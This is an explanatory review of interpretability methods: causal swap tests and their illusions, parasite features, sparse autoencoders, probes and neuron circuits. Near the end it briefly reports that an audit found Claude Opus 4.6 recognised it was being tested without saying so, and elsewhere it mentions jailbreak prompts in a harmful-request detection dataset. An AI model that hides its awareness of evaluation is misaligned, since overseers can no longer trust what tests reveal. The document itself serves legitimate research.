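Conflicting explanations can pass even when nobody trains a map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network is small enough that the search could cover every group of neurons that might store an intermediate step. The paper tested only two candidate algorithms, and both reached a perfect IIA, each at several different places in the network.

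Starting from the network instead of a hypothesis did not help. Many parts of the network computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each of these parts had several consistent interpretations of which logical step each neuron carried out.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but name different algorithms or locations. Explanations at different levels of detail need not conflict.

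The swap test is unusually easy to pass on XOR, because four possible inputs give only 16 ordered pairs of base and source, which rule out few hypotheses. A task in ordinary language offers far more pairs, but a good score for one hypothesis is still little evidence for or against untested ones.

The paper discusses one reply, that an explanation need not be unique as long as it supports prediction or control. This seems right up to a point, but two explanations that agree on every tested swap may still disagree about a new kind of input or about which neurons to edit, and anyone relying on them then needs to know which is correct. The paper also suggests requiring an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

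### Swaps that wake a dormant direction

Makelov and colleagues described what they call an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It needs only two coordinates. Suppose that the coordinate a is −1 for one kind of sentence and 1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The coordinate b would change the answer if it moved to 1 or −1, but it is 0 on all normal inputs. Take a base with (a, b) = (−1, 0) and a source with (1, 0). Swapping both coordinates gives (1, 0), and the answer stays the same. Now swap only the component along the diagonal between the two axes:

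(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

This changes the answer because b is now 1, a value it had in neither run. DAS trains its directions to produce the expected answer, so it could learn this diagonal and lead researchers to report a variable that the network never uses.

The researchers found such a direction in a feed-forward layer of a real language model, on prompts that mention two names in different orders. They split the direction into a part that has no effect on the layer's output and a part that does. The part with no effect was clearly better at separating the two kinds of prompt.

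Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 to the earlier paper, which Geiger had also co-written. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a genuine variable can also have a part that later layers ignore. A layer that writes a property into the activation need not write it only along directions that later layers use, so the ignored part is not evidence of an illusion. How dormant the other part is matters more, and that is a matter of degree.

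*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats the illusion as part of a wider problem in which interventions can push activations outside the range they have on normal inputs. In the example above, the network never reaches the state (0, 1) on its own. Such a departure is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway.

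*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers another explanation for effects that seem too large. It compares each learned swap with an untrained swap of the whole activation at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of swapping parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of swapping the whole. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, swapping along the diagonal moves b by +1, swapping along the other diagonal moves it by −1, and swapping the whole moves it by 0.

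Swapping a learned direction often moves a model's answer too far. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the target answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions that overshoot. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced it with a squared error that is smallest when the swap has the same effect as replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this brought the two effects close together just before the output. At many places inside the network, directions found by DAS with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, sometimes where the whole swap had no significant effect. A large effect alone is therefore weak evidence that DAS has isolated a variable, whichever side is right about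 dormant directions.

### Parasite features

The 2026 paper by Sutter and colleagues describes a more general failure, in which neither direction has to be unused or dormant. Its example is a false rule of English grammar, that the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman. A language model has information about the subject's gender, and some direction in the model makes plural verbs more likely. An alignment map can join the two, so that swapping "gender" changes the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It links a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, to a steering direction, which changes the output, although the two are causally unrelated in the network's normal computation.

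The algebra shows why flexible linear maps are prone to this. Swapping one coordinate changes the activation to

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction from which the map reads the variable and w is the direction along which it writes the new value. In a rotation, r and w are the same vector. In a general invertible linear map they can differ, as long as r · w = 1. If the discriminative direction d and the steering direction s are at right angles, we can choose

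r = d, w = d + λs

for any number λ. Suppose the two groups of inputs are at least 10 apart along d and differ by at most 1 within each group. With λ = 0.5, a swap between groups pushes the activation at least 5 along s, and a swap within a group pushes it at most 0.5. If 5 is always enough to change the output and 0.5 never is, the false causal model passes on every pair.

Sutter and colleagues prove this for linear maps and give a similar theorem for rotations with stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify the difference between the groups, so the groups must already be far apart compared with the range of the inputs along s.

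The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the activation, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates, and the experimenter swaps one of these. Such a map made gender control the verb in Pythia-1b. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar map made the topic of a review control the model's judgement of it. On average, swapping between food and entertainment made the target judgement 37 times more probable relative to the other, with nouns and adjectives that did not occur in training. Plain rotations may find parasites too. They were weaker on the verb task in two of the three models tested, but in GPT-2 Medium they did about as well as the more flexible maps, and at the best layer they raised the relative odds of the target verb more than twelvefold.

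#### The carry in two-digit addition

The carry in addition is more likely to mislead people than the gender parasite, because it is plausible that a model uses a carry and implausible that gender controls the verb in English. A public benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers using a carry variable, which is true when the final digits add up to more than 9. In 27 + 64 = 91, the carry is true because 7 + 4 = 11. In 18 + 11 = 29, it is false because 8 + 1 = 9. If we run the first sum with the carry from the second, the tens digit should fall by one, and the output should be 81.

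Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but earlier work with rotations could not find this variable in the model. The slightly more flexible map could, and swaps made with it produced answers like 81. Taken alone, this result suggests that the model contains the variable.

Sutter and colleagues then used the same kind of map to try to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. With an amount of 3, for example, the swap should turn 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition contains such a step, but the swaps gave the expected answer at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. Because the test can be passed with all of these amounts, it can't support the claim that 10 is special.

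Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. In ten control trials, removing random two-dimensional subspaces at the same layer left an average accuracy of 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13. The discovered subspace therefore seems to matter slightly more than a random one, but the difference is about three sums in a thousand. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry, removing the subspace should have spoiled many more answers if Llama depended on it for the carry. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that Llama does not depend on it, since other parts of a network can compensate for what an ablation removes.

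The result doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, because it might store one in a non-linear form. The concept of "causally unrelated" directions is also open to some dispute, since Sutter and colleagues don't define it exactly. They give only two conditions that they think are generally sufficient: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or they do not interact in the network's computation. Rotations' failure on the carry favours restricted maps, because the parasite failed the stricter test.

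### Checks on a high score

Each of these checks catches some false matches and misses others.

1. **Restrict the map.** Start with single neurons or a rotation, and report how the score changes as the map becomes more flexible. A jump may mean that the network stores the variable in a complicated way, or that the map is doing the work, so it calls for further checks.

2. **Try a causal model that must be false.** Train the same kind of map on a network with random weights, or on a nonsensical variable such as a carry worth 3. If it scores about as well, the original score means little.

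3. **Swap the whole activation at the same place.** A learned part that has a larger effect than the whole needs an explanation. Tanyel and Ayvaz designed this comparison for tasks in which the expected answer after the swap is the source's own answer. It doesn't apply directly to the carry, where the expected answer, 81, belongs to neither input. IIA can also hide an excess, because it records only which answer wins.

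4. **Test on kinds of input that were absent from training.** A random held-out sample is not enough. New names exposed the flexible maps in the Pythia experiment. But the parasite in the review task survived a change of vocabulary, since new words for food still fell on the same side of the discriminative direction.

5. **Ablate the subspace**, and compare the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. This works only if the network can do the task. It could not be applied to the gender rule, which Pythia doesn't follow in the first place.

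6. **Plot the outcome of interventions across the subspace.** For a two-dimensional subspace, move the activation of a randomly chosen prompt to each point of a grid and record how the output changes. With ordinary agreement between subject and verb, which Sutter and colleagues used as a genuine case, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. In the carry plot, both groups of prompts lay in a central region where the output did not change. One diagonal separated the groups, and the regions that add or subtract 10 lay at opposite ends of the other diagonal. Such a plot is practical only for very small subspaces, far smaller than the ones that held the price variables in Alpaca.

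## Finding features with sparse dictionaries

The swap test works only if somebody has already guessed the causal model. Sparse autoencoders instead turn the network's activations into a long list of candidate variables, and people work out afterwards what each one stands for.

The method assumes that features are directions and that only a few of them are active on any one token. If so, a search through millions of activation vectors should find the directions that recur in different combinations. Neuroscientists applied this idea to natural images in the 1990s. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. The paper studied a list of 4,096 directions in detail and argued that the typical one was interpretable. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with a list of 34 million directions,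 and OpenAI extended it to GPT-4. Most of the evidence about whether such directions match anything the network uses came later.

### The autoencoder, and three features in two dimensions

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is an activation vector h from one place in the language model, whose weights stay fixed. An encoder turns h into a list of strengths z, and a decoder turns the strengths back into a vector h′:

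z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)
h′ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The encoder uses each row of the matrix W to measure how well the activation matches one direction. The constants in c set how large a match must be to give a strength above zero. The decoder multiplies each direction d by its strength and adds up the results. The encoder subtracts the constant vector b, and the decoder adds it back. The list of directions is the dictionary. Papers usually call its entries "features" or "latents", but "entry" does not imply that the network uses the direction.

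Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

loss = |h − h′|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared error is lower when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second term, called an L1 penalty, adds λ for each unit of strength, so it favours explanations with few active entries. The directions must have length 1. Barez and colleagues explain that training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making any entry inactive.

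Suppose that a network stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). These two numbers don't determine the three strengths, because the three directions sum to zero. Strengths of (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (5, 3, 3) all produce (2, 0). Their totals are 2, 5 and 11, so the penalty selects (2, 0, 0), which is correct. An encoder whose rows equal the three directions computes these strengths in one step. The matches are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU changes the negative ones to 0.

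The penalty also makes training produce strengths that are slightly too low, an effect known as shrinkage. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 2 gives no error and a penalty of 0.80. A strength of 1.8 gives an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a lower total of 0.76.

The scheme works less well when features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 2. The activation is then (1, 1.73), and the same encoder gives strengths of 1, 1 and 0, half of what they should be. If the dictionary had a fourth entry in the direction (0.5, 0.87), it could reconstruct the activation exactly using only that entry, at strength 2. The sparsity penalty would be lower than with two entries whose strengths total 4, so the loss favors an entry for "1 and 2 together" even though the network has no such feature.

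### Choosing a dictionary

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better and makes finer distinctions, but it takes more compute to train and more work to label, and it may draw some distinctions the network doesn't make. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough dictionary might have nine entries, one for each combination, which wouldn't show that the network treats colour and shape separately. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every data point. Barez and colleagues report that dictionaries for the middle layers usually have four to eight times as many entries as the activation has dimensions.

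The number of entries active at once also matters. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether entries in Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, could identify the first letter of a word. With few active entries, an entry for a letter was usually right when it was active but missed many words. Increasing the number of active entries reduced the misses but produced more false alarms. The best compromise was about 25 to 50 active entries per token in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, though this varied by letter.

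Researchers have developed several ways to enforce sparsity, mostly to avoid shrinkage:

| Variant | How it keeps most entries inactive | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Penalises the total strength | Strengths come out too low |
| Gated | Decides separately whether an entry is active and how strongly | A more complex encoder, and λ still needs tuning |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each entry | The most tuning |
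| Top-k | Keeps the k strongest entries on each token | Simple and complex tokens get the same number |
| Batch top-k | Keeps a fixed total over a batch of tokens | Needs a separate threshold once training is over |

At equal sparsity, JumpReLU has given the most accurate reconstructions, but Barez and colleagues warn that such gains do not reliably improve results on practical tasks. Top-k is the easiest to use because the user just sets k, often between 32 and 150. JumpReLU and top-k dictionaries tend to contain some entries that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and are hard to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced this in JumpReLU to a penalty that controls only how often entries are active on average. When they added a term that grows with the square of each entry's frequency, most of these entries disappeared and reconstruction became slightly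 less accurate.

"Matryoshka" dictionaries, named after nested Russian dolls, change the training objective in another way. The first few hundred entries, for instance, must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first few thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. The small inner dictionary has no room for narrow entries, so it has to learn broad ones. The tradeoff is that training no longer minimizes only the full dictionary's error. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought this approach had brought substantial progress on absorption, one of the failures described below.

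The choice of layer determines what a dictionary can contain. By layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, attention has moved the information about a word's first letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activations at the word itself has little effect after that. Researchers most often study the residual stream of the middle layers. For feed-forward layers, many now use a transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input.

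### Labelling the entries

Training produces a dictionary of numbered directions without names. To name an entry, researchers run a large body of text through the language model and collect the passages on which the entry is most active. If the top twenty passages are all in Arabic, they label the entry "Arabic text". Since dictionaries have thousands or millions of entries, another language model usually writes the labels. Researchers then test the labels on new passages.

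In Smith and colleagues' procedure, the labelling model is given the strongest examples, examples from each lower range of activation, and random passages on which the entry is inactive. It then estimates, from the label alone, how active the entry is on unlabelled passages. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the real values. Another test, called detection, takes less compute because the model judges only whether the entry is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each entry. The labels in their dictionaries of 32,768 entries scored 0.72 on average, where 1 is perfect.

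The top examples show only an entry's strongest activations. If an entry is active on 10,000 passages and the strongest twenty are legal citations, we still don't know what activates it in the other 9,980. When directions overlap, as in the earlier example of five features around a circle, an entry with too low a threshold will also respond weakly to neighbouring features, which its label doesn't describe. Smith and colleagues note that small activations often make no sense to a human reader. These activations are still part of the reconstruction, however, and later layers may respond to them. Anyone who uses the entry as a variable in a causal model should therefore check the label over the whole range of strengths, or state the strength above which it applies.

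A label can also be too narrow. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes a study of how small models handle relative clauses. Some entries seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but in their strongest examples, many of these appeared to stand for something more specific. Entries for intermediate steps, such as a counter inside a loop, might have no recognisable pattern in the text.

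Average label scores can also hide bad entries. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most entries each respond to one pair of adjacent words, while a small minority are always active and do nearly all the reconstruction. The average score would be high because the word pairs are easy to describe, but a person looking at any given sentence would mostly see entries without a clear meaning. Weighting each score by how often the entry is active exposes the problem.

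### How dictionaries fail

**Dead entries** are never or almost never active. According to Barez and colleagues, they can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. They are easy to find by counting how often each entry is active, for example by flagging those active on fewer than 0.01% of tokens. The cause may be a bad starting direction or a penalty that made the entry inactive early in training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead entries to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed badly.

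**Splitting** occurs when one entry in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one entry for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". A classifier using both entries identified the letter much better than a classifier using one, and such an improvement is a practical sign of a split. Splits of this kind do little harm if the user finds all the entries.

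**Absorption** is harder to notice. It occurs when one feature implies another, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S". Suppose both features have strength 1 and lie at right angles. Separate entries for the two would have a total strength of 2 on the word "short". A single entry pointing diagonally between them reconstructs the same activation at a strength of 1.41. The loss is therefore lower when the entry for "short" also supplies the information about S and the entry for "starts with S" is inactive on this word.

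Chanin and colleagues first showed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the entry for the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was present. They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One entry in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. A different entry was active, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S. This effect came from the entry's component along the "starts with S" direction, because ablating the entry had no significant effect once that component alone was removed from it.

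Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general entry is completely inactive and a single other entry takes over. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, also counts partial absorption and absorption by several entries. Reading the examples that activate an entry most strongly cannot reveal the problem, since they may all fit the label. The user has to look for words that should activate the entry but do not, which requires a classifier or a list of known cases. In a causal model, a variable called "starts with S" would have exceptions that nobody could guess from its name.

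**Different random seeds give different dictionaries.** Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each entry in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) The paired dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 entries in Pythia-160M and 30% of their 131,000 entries in Llama 3 8B. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than top-k ones, and larger dictionaries overlapped less. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one of them appeared in no other. Some of these entries had excellent labels, including one with a label score of 0.865 that was active on abbreviated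 country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

A dictionary is therefore an incomplete inventory of a network's features, but a later experiment suggests that the disagreement between runs matters less than the percentages imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. On average, an entry had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this experiment used a different model and layer type and compared only decoder directions. Most entries were either stable, reappearing nearly always, or unstable, reappearing almost never. Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable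 entries mostly represented rare, superficial patterns such as fragments of words. The researchers also pooled entries from several runs and kept those most likely to reappear, which produced a more stable dictionary that explained about as much of the variance as an ordinary one.

**Curved or multi-dimensional features** are one likely source of this instability. If a network stores the days of the week on a circle, the feature occupies a plane, and no single direction in that plane is the right one. The three directions from the toy case describe the plane equally well if they are all rotated by 60 degrees. Each rotated direction has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest counterparts in the original dictionary, so the test for shared entries would find none. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-2, where the unstable entries of different runs lay largely in the same lower-dimensional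 part of the activation space, even though the individual directions differed. For such features, the variable in a causal model should be the position in the plane, and someone has to recognise that several entries belong together.

### High scores on untrained networks

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations and how well its labels score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested these measures on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Then they trained top-k dictionaries on both the trained and the random networks, and had a language model label 100 entries from each dictionary. To score a label, they gave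 it to the language model in a separate prompt, along with a passage in which certain tokens were marked, and asked whether the entry was active on those tokens.

The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in many settings, especially in the larger models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. Label scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the scores do respond to some structure.

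The structure may come from the text. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare, and a random network can pass on enough of its token vector for a dictionary to find a direction for it. "Active on the word *serendipitous*" is then an accurate label, but it describes the input rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found further support for this reading when they measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the entries became more abstract, while most entries in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the dictionaries for the trained networks did contain something more, but the usual scores did not measure it. A researcher who claims that an entry reflects learned computation should show that a random network has no equally good entry.

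Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the true features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four dictionary designs on such data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the result shows that a dictionary can reconstruct its data well even when most of its features are wrong.

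### The comparison with linear probes

If dictionaries find the concepts a network uses, a classifier built on a few entries should do well on practical tasks. In 2025 Smith and colleagues tested this on detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. They expected the dictionary to have an advantage on new kinds of data, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful entries should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are text added to trick a model into complying. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including other jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful.

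An ordinary linear probe on the activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on the new data, where 0.5 is chance. The best single dictionary entry could not fit the training data well. Classifiers using about twenty entries fit the training data and did well on further prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the probe on the new data. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed about half of that gap.

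The failure was partly due to information the dictionary had lost. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the originals, while the difference on familiar data was only 0.002. But the researchers could not tell how much of the failure this explained. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many entries to express it. They cite similar results from other groups, including a study of many datasets in which dictionary-based probes rarely won. The team afterwards gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept them as a tool. The experiment covers one concept and mostly one layer of one model, so the wider pattern of results is more persuasive than this case alone.

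### Looking for concepts nobody has named

A linear probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already know which concept to look for. Defenders of dictionaries reply that the real purpose of dictionaries is to find unknown concepts, and that losing to probes on a known concept is weak evidence of how well they do that. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend supervised methods for a known target and dictionaries for exploration.

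The DeepMind study also shows how a dictionary can be useful. Early on, one of the entries that best separated harmless from harmful prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team corrected this and other accidental differences before the comparison, so the linear probe that outperformed the dictionary also benefited from the dictionary's use.

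Finding such flaws may not require a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with simple baselines, both for accidental correlations and for poor-quality data. One baseline was to train an ordinary probe and read the passages that activate it most strongly. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers report that early results repeatedly favoured dictionaries, but the advantage disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues still saw promise in auditing, where investigators look for hidden problems in a model.

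*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) supports a modest version of the defence, in which a dictionary proposes candidates that still need testing. Munigety trained a dictionary on GPT-2 small with sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must supply the recipient's name. Some entries were highly selective for a single name. Ablating one of them reduced that name's lead by about 0.7 logits, but the model was still correct on 98% of prompts when fifteen were ablated together. The most selective entries also tended to have smaller effects than moderately selective ones. This is a small study of one task by one researcher, but it illustrates why a striking set of examples does not establish that the network depends on an entry.

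Munigety describes a new alternative to dictionaries, the natural language autoencoder, in which one copy of a language model writes a description of an activation and a second copy reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to list the concepts in advance, and people can read the descriptions directly. Researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found signs that the model had recognised it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. However, the descriptions contain some false claims about the model's input text, and further training does not make these less frequent. General claims are more often correct than specific ones, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear only once.

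## Using neurons or pieces of the weights as the units

A sparse dictionary only approximates the activations it was trained on, so an explanation built from its entries inherits its errors. Two alternatives avoid this. One uses the model's own neurons as the variables, and the other splits the weight matrices into small parts and looks for the few that the model needs on a given input.

By 2023 most researchers had given up on using neurons as the units. That year, a project at OpenAI used automated tools to try to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the project interpreted only 1.7% of them, or about 5,200. Circuits made of neurons also seemed to need far more units than circuits made of dictionary entries.

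### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace much of that second disadvantage to the way earlier researchers ran the comparison. Their main test was agreement between subject and verb in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example pairs the beginning of a sentence with a version whose subject has the other number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The quantity to explain is the lead, in logits, of the right verb form over the wrong one. The researchers scored each neuron's contribution to the lead on 300 pairs and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then set all other neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the lead survived on 40 new pairs:

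faithfulness = (lead with only the circuit intact − lead with everything ablated) / (lead in the full model − lead with everything ablated)

If the lead is 4 logits in the full model, 0 in the fully ablated model, and 3.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. If the circuit is complete, almost none of the lead should remain.

The first problem with earlier comparisons was that they treated the entries of the feed-forward layer's output vector as neurons, although the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together in that vector. Before the mixing, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training. Using the neurons' activations from before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

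The second problem was the scoring method. Integrated gradients, the usual choice, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the slope of the lead along the way. This is slow, and the results are noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds parts of the nonlinear functions fixed. For example, Llama's neurons use the function x·σ(x), where σ(x) rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2, the function's value is 1.76 and its slope is 1.09. Multiplying the slope by the input would give the input a score of 2.18, more than the whole output. RelP fixes σ(x) at its current value, 0.88, so the score is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which matches the output. It treats the attention weights and the rescaling steps similarly. The network is then linear for that one input, and a single backward pass scores every neuron. The ablation tests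 still use the original model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons (counting one neuron at two token positions as two) were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and neurons did about as well as dictionary entries for the same layers. The dictionaries had a slight advantage in this comparison, because their circuits could include an "error" node for whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. Neurons also did well when the researchers scored them without matched pairs, which is important because most behaviours don't have a ready-made opposite.

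The connections between neurons are much harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and reached a faithfulness of just over 80% by keeping about 100,000 connections, which is too many to inspect by hand.

Their second task was a set of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", put to the chat version of the same model. For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in a different model in 2025, using a kind of transcoder. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas"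 group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter in the way their labels suggest. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and the other 234 also scored highly. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

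### The cat-and-car neuron reread

A small circuit can exist even if most neurons have no clear meaning. Nick Cammarata argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that most neurons do have a clear meaning and that the field misread the evidence against this. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata worked on the 2023 project at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

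The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces, pool tables and V-shaped flames, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that rounded shapes lower its activation. The V-shape label is more useful than one invented just to cover cats and cars, because it also fits these other images.

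Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks the architecture made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made the result look worse. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If superposition were simply the result of having too few neurons for the network's concepts, much of the problem should have remained at the same size. This is his strongest evidence, though it comes from an image model.

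For the mixtures that remain, he proposes a mechanism called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern, then comes to respond to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, which contained "pr" words once decoded and translated. In recursive generalization, patterns share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, so the pairing is a clue to what the neuron does, whereas in superposition they share it because they rarely occur together, so we learn almost nothing from the pairing.

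### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

In the essay, Cammarata used AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In the much newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number that can be positive or negative. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. The two signs can therefore have different functions, and Cammarata counts them separately.

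The blogger thezvi, who thinks highly of the work, warns in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. The units differ, since a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative is polysemantic as a neuron but counts as two clean poles. The models differ too. Only the 70% figure is for the same model as the 1.7%, and even there the question had changed. The 2023 figure counts neurons for which the automated explanations of the time worked, while the new figure counts neurons that seem, on inspection, to have one main meaning. A neuron can pass the second test even if no short description would let anyone predict its activations. For a random sample of 500, the sampling error on the 70% would be only about 4 points either way, so the main uncertainty is in how the neurons were judged.

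Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to this standard. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Cammarata argues in the essay that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because those meanings are similar from the network's point of view. He thinks calling a neuron polysemantic often describes the observer's knowledge more than the neuron.

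The dispute is partly about what the label is for. Someone exploring a model can learn a lot from knowing that "diy" and "do it yourself" belong together. But someone using the neuron as a variable in a causal model needs to predict its value on new text, and the label "iy" gives no way to predict "do it yourself". For that purpose, Nanda's stricter standard seems right.

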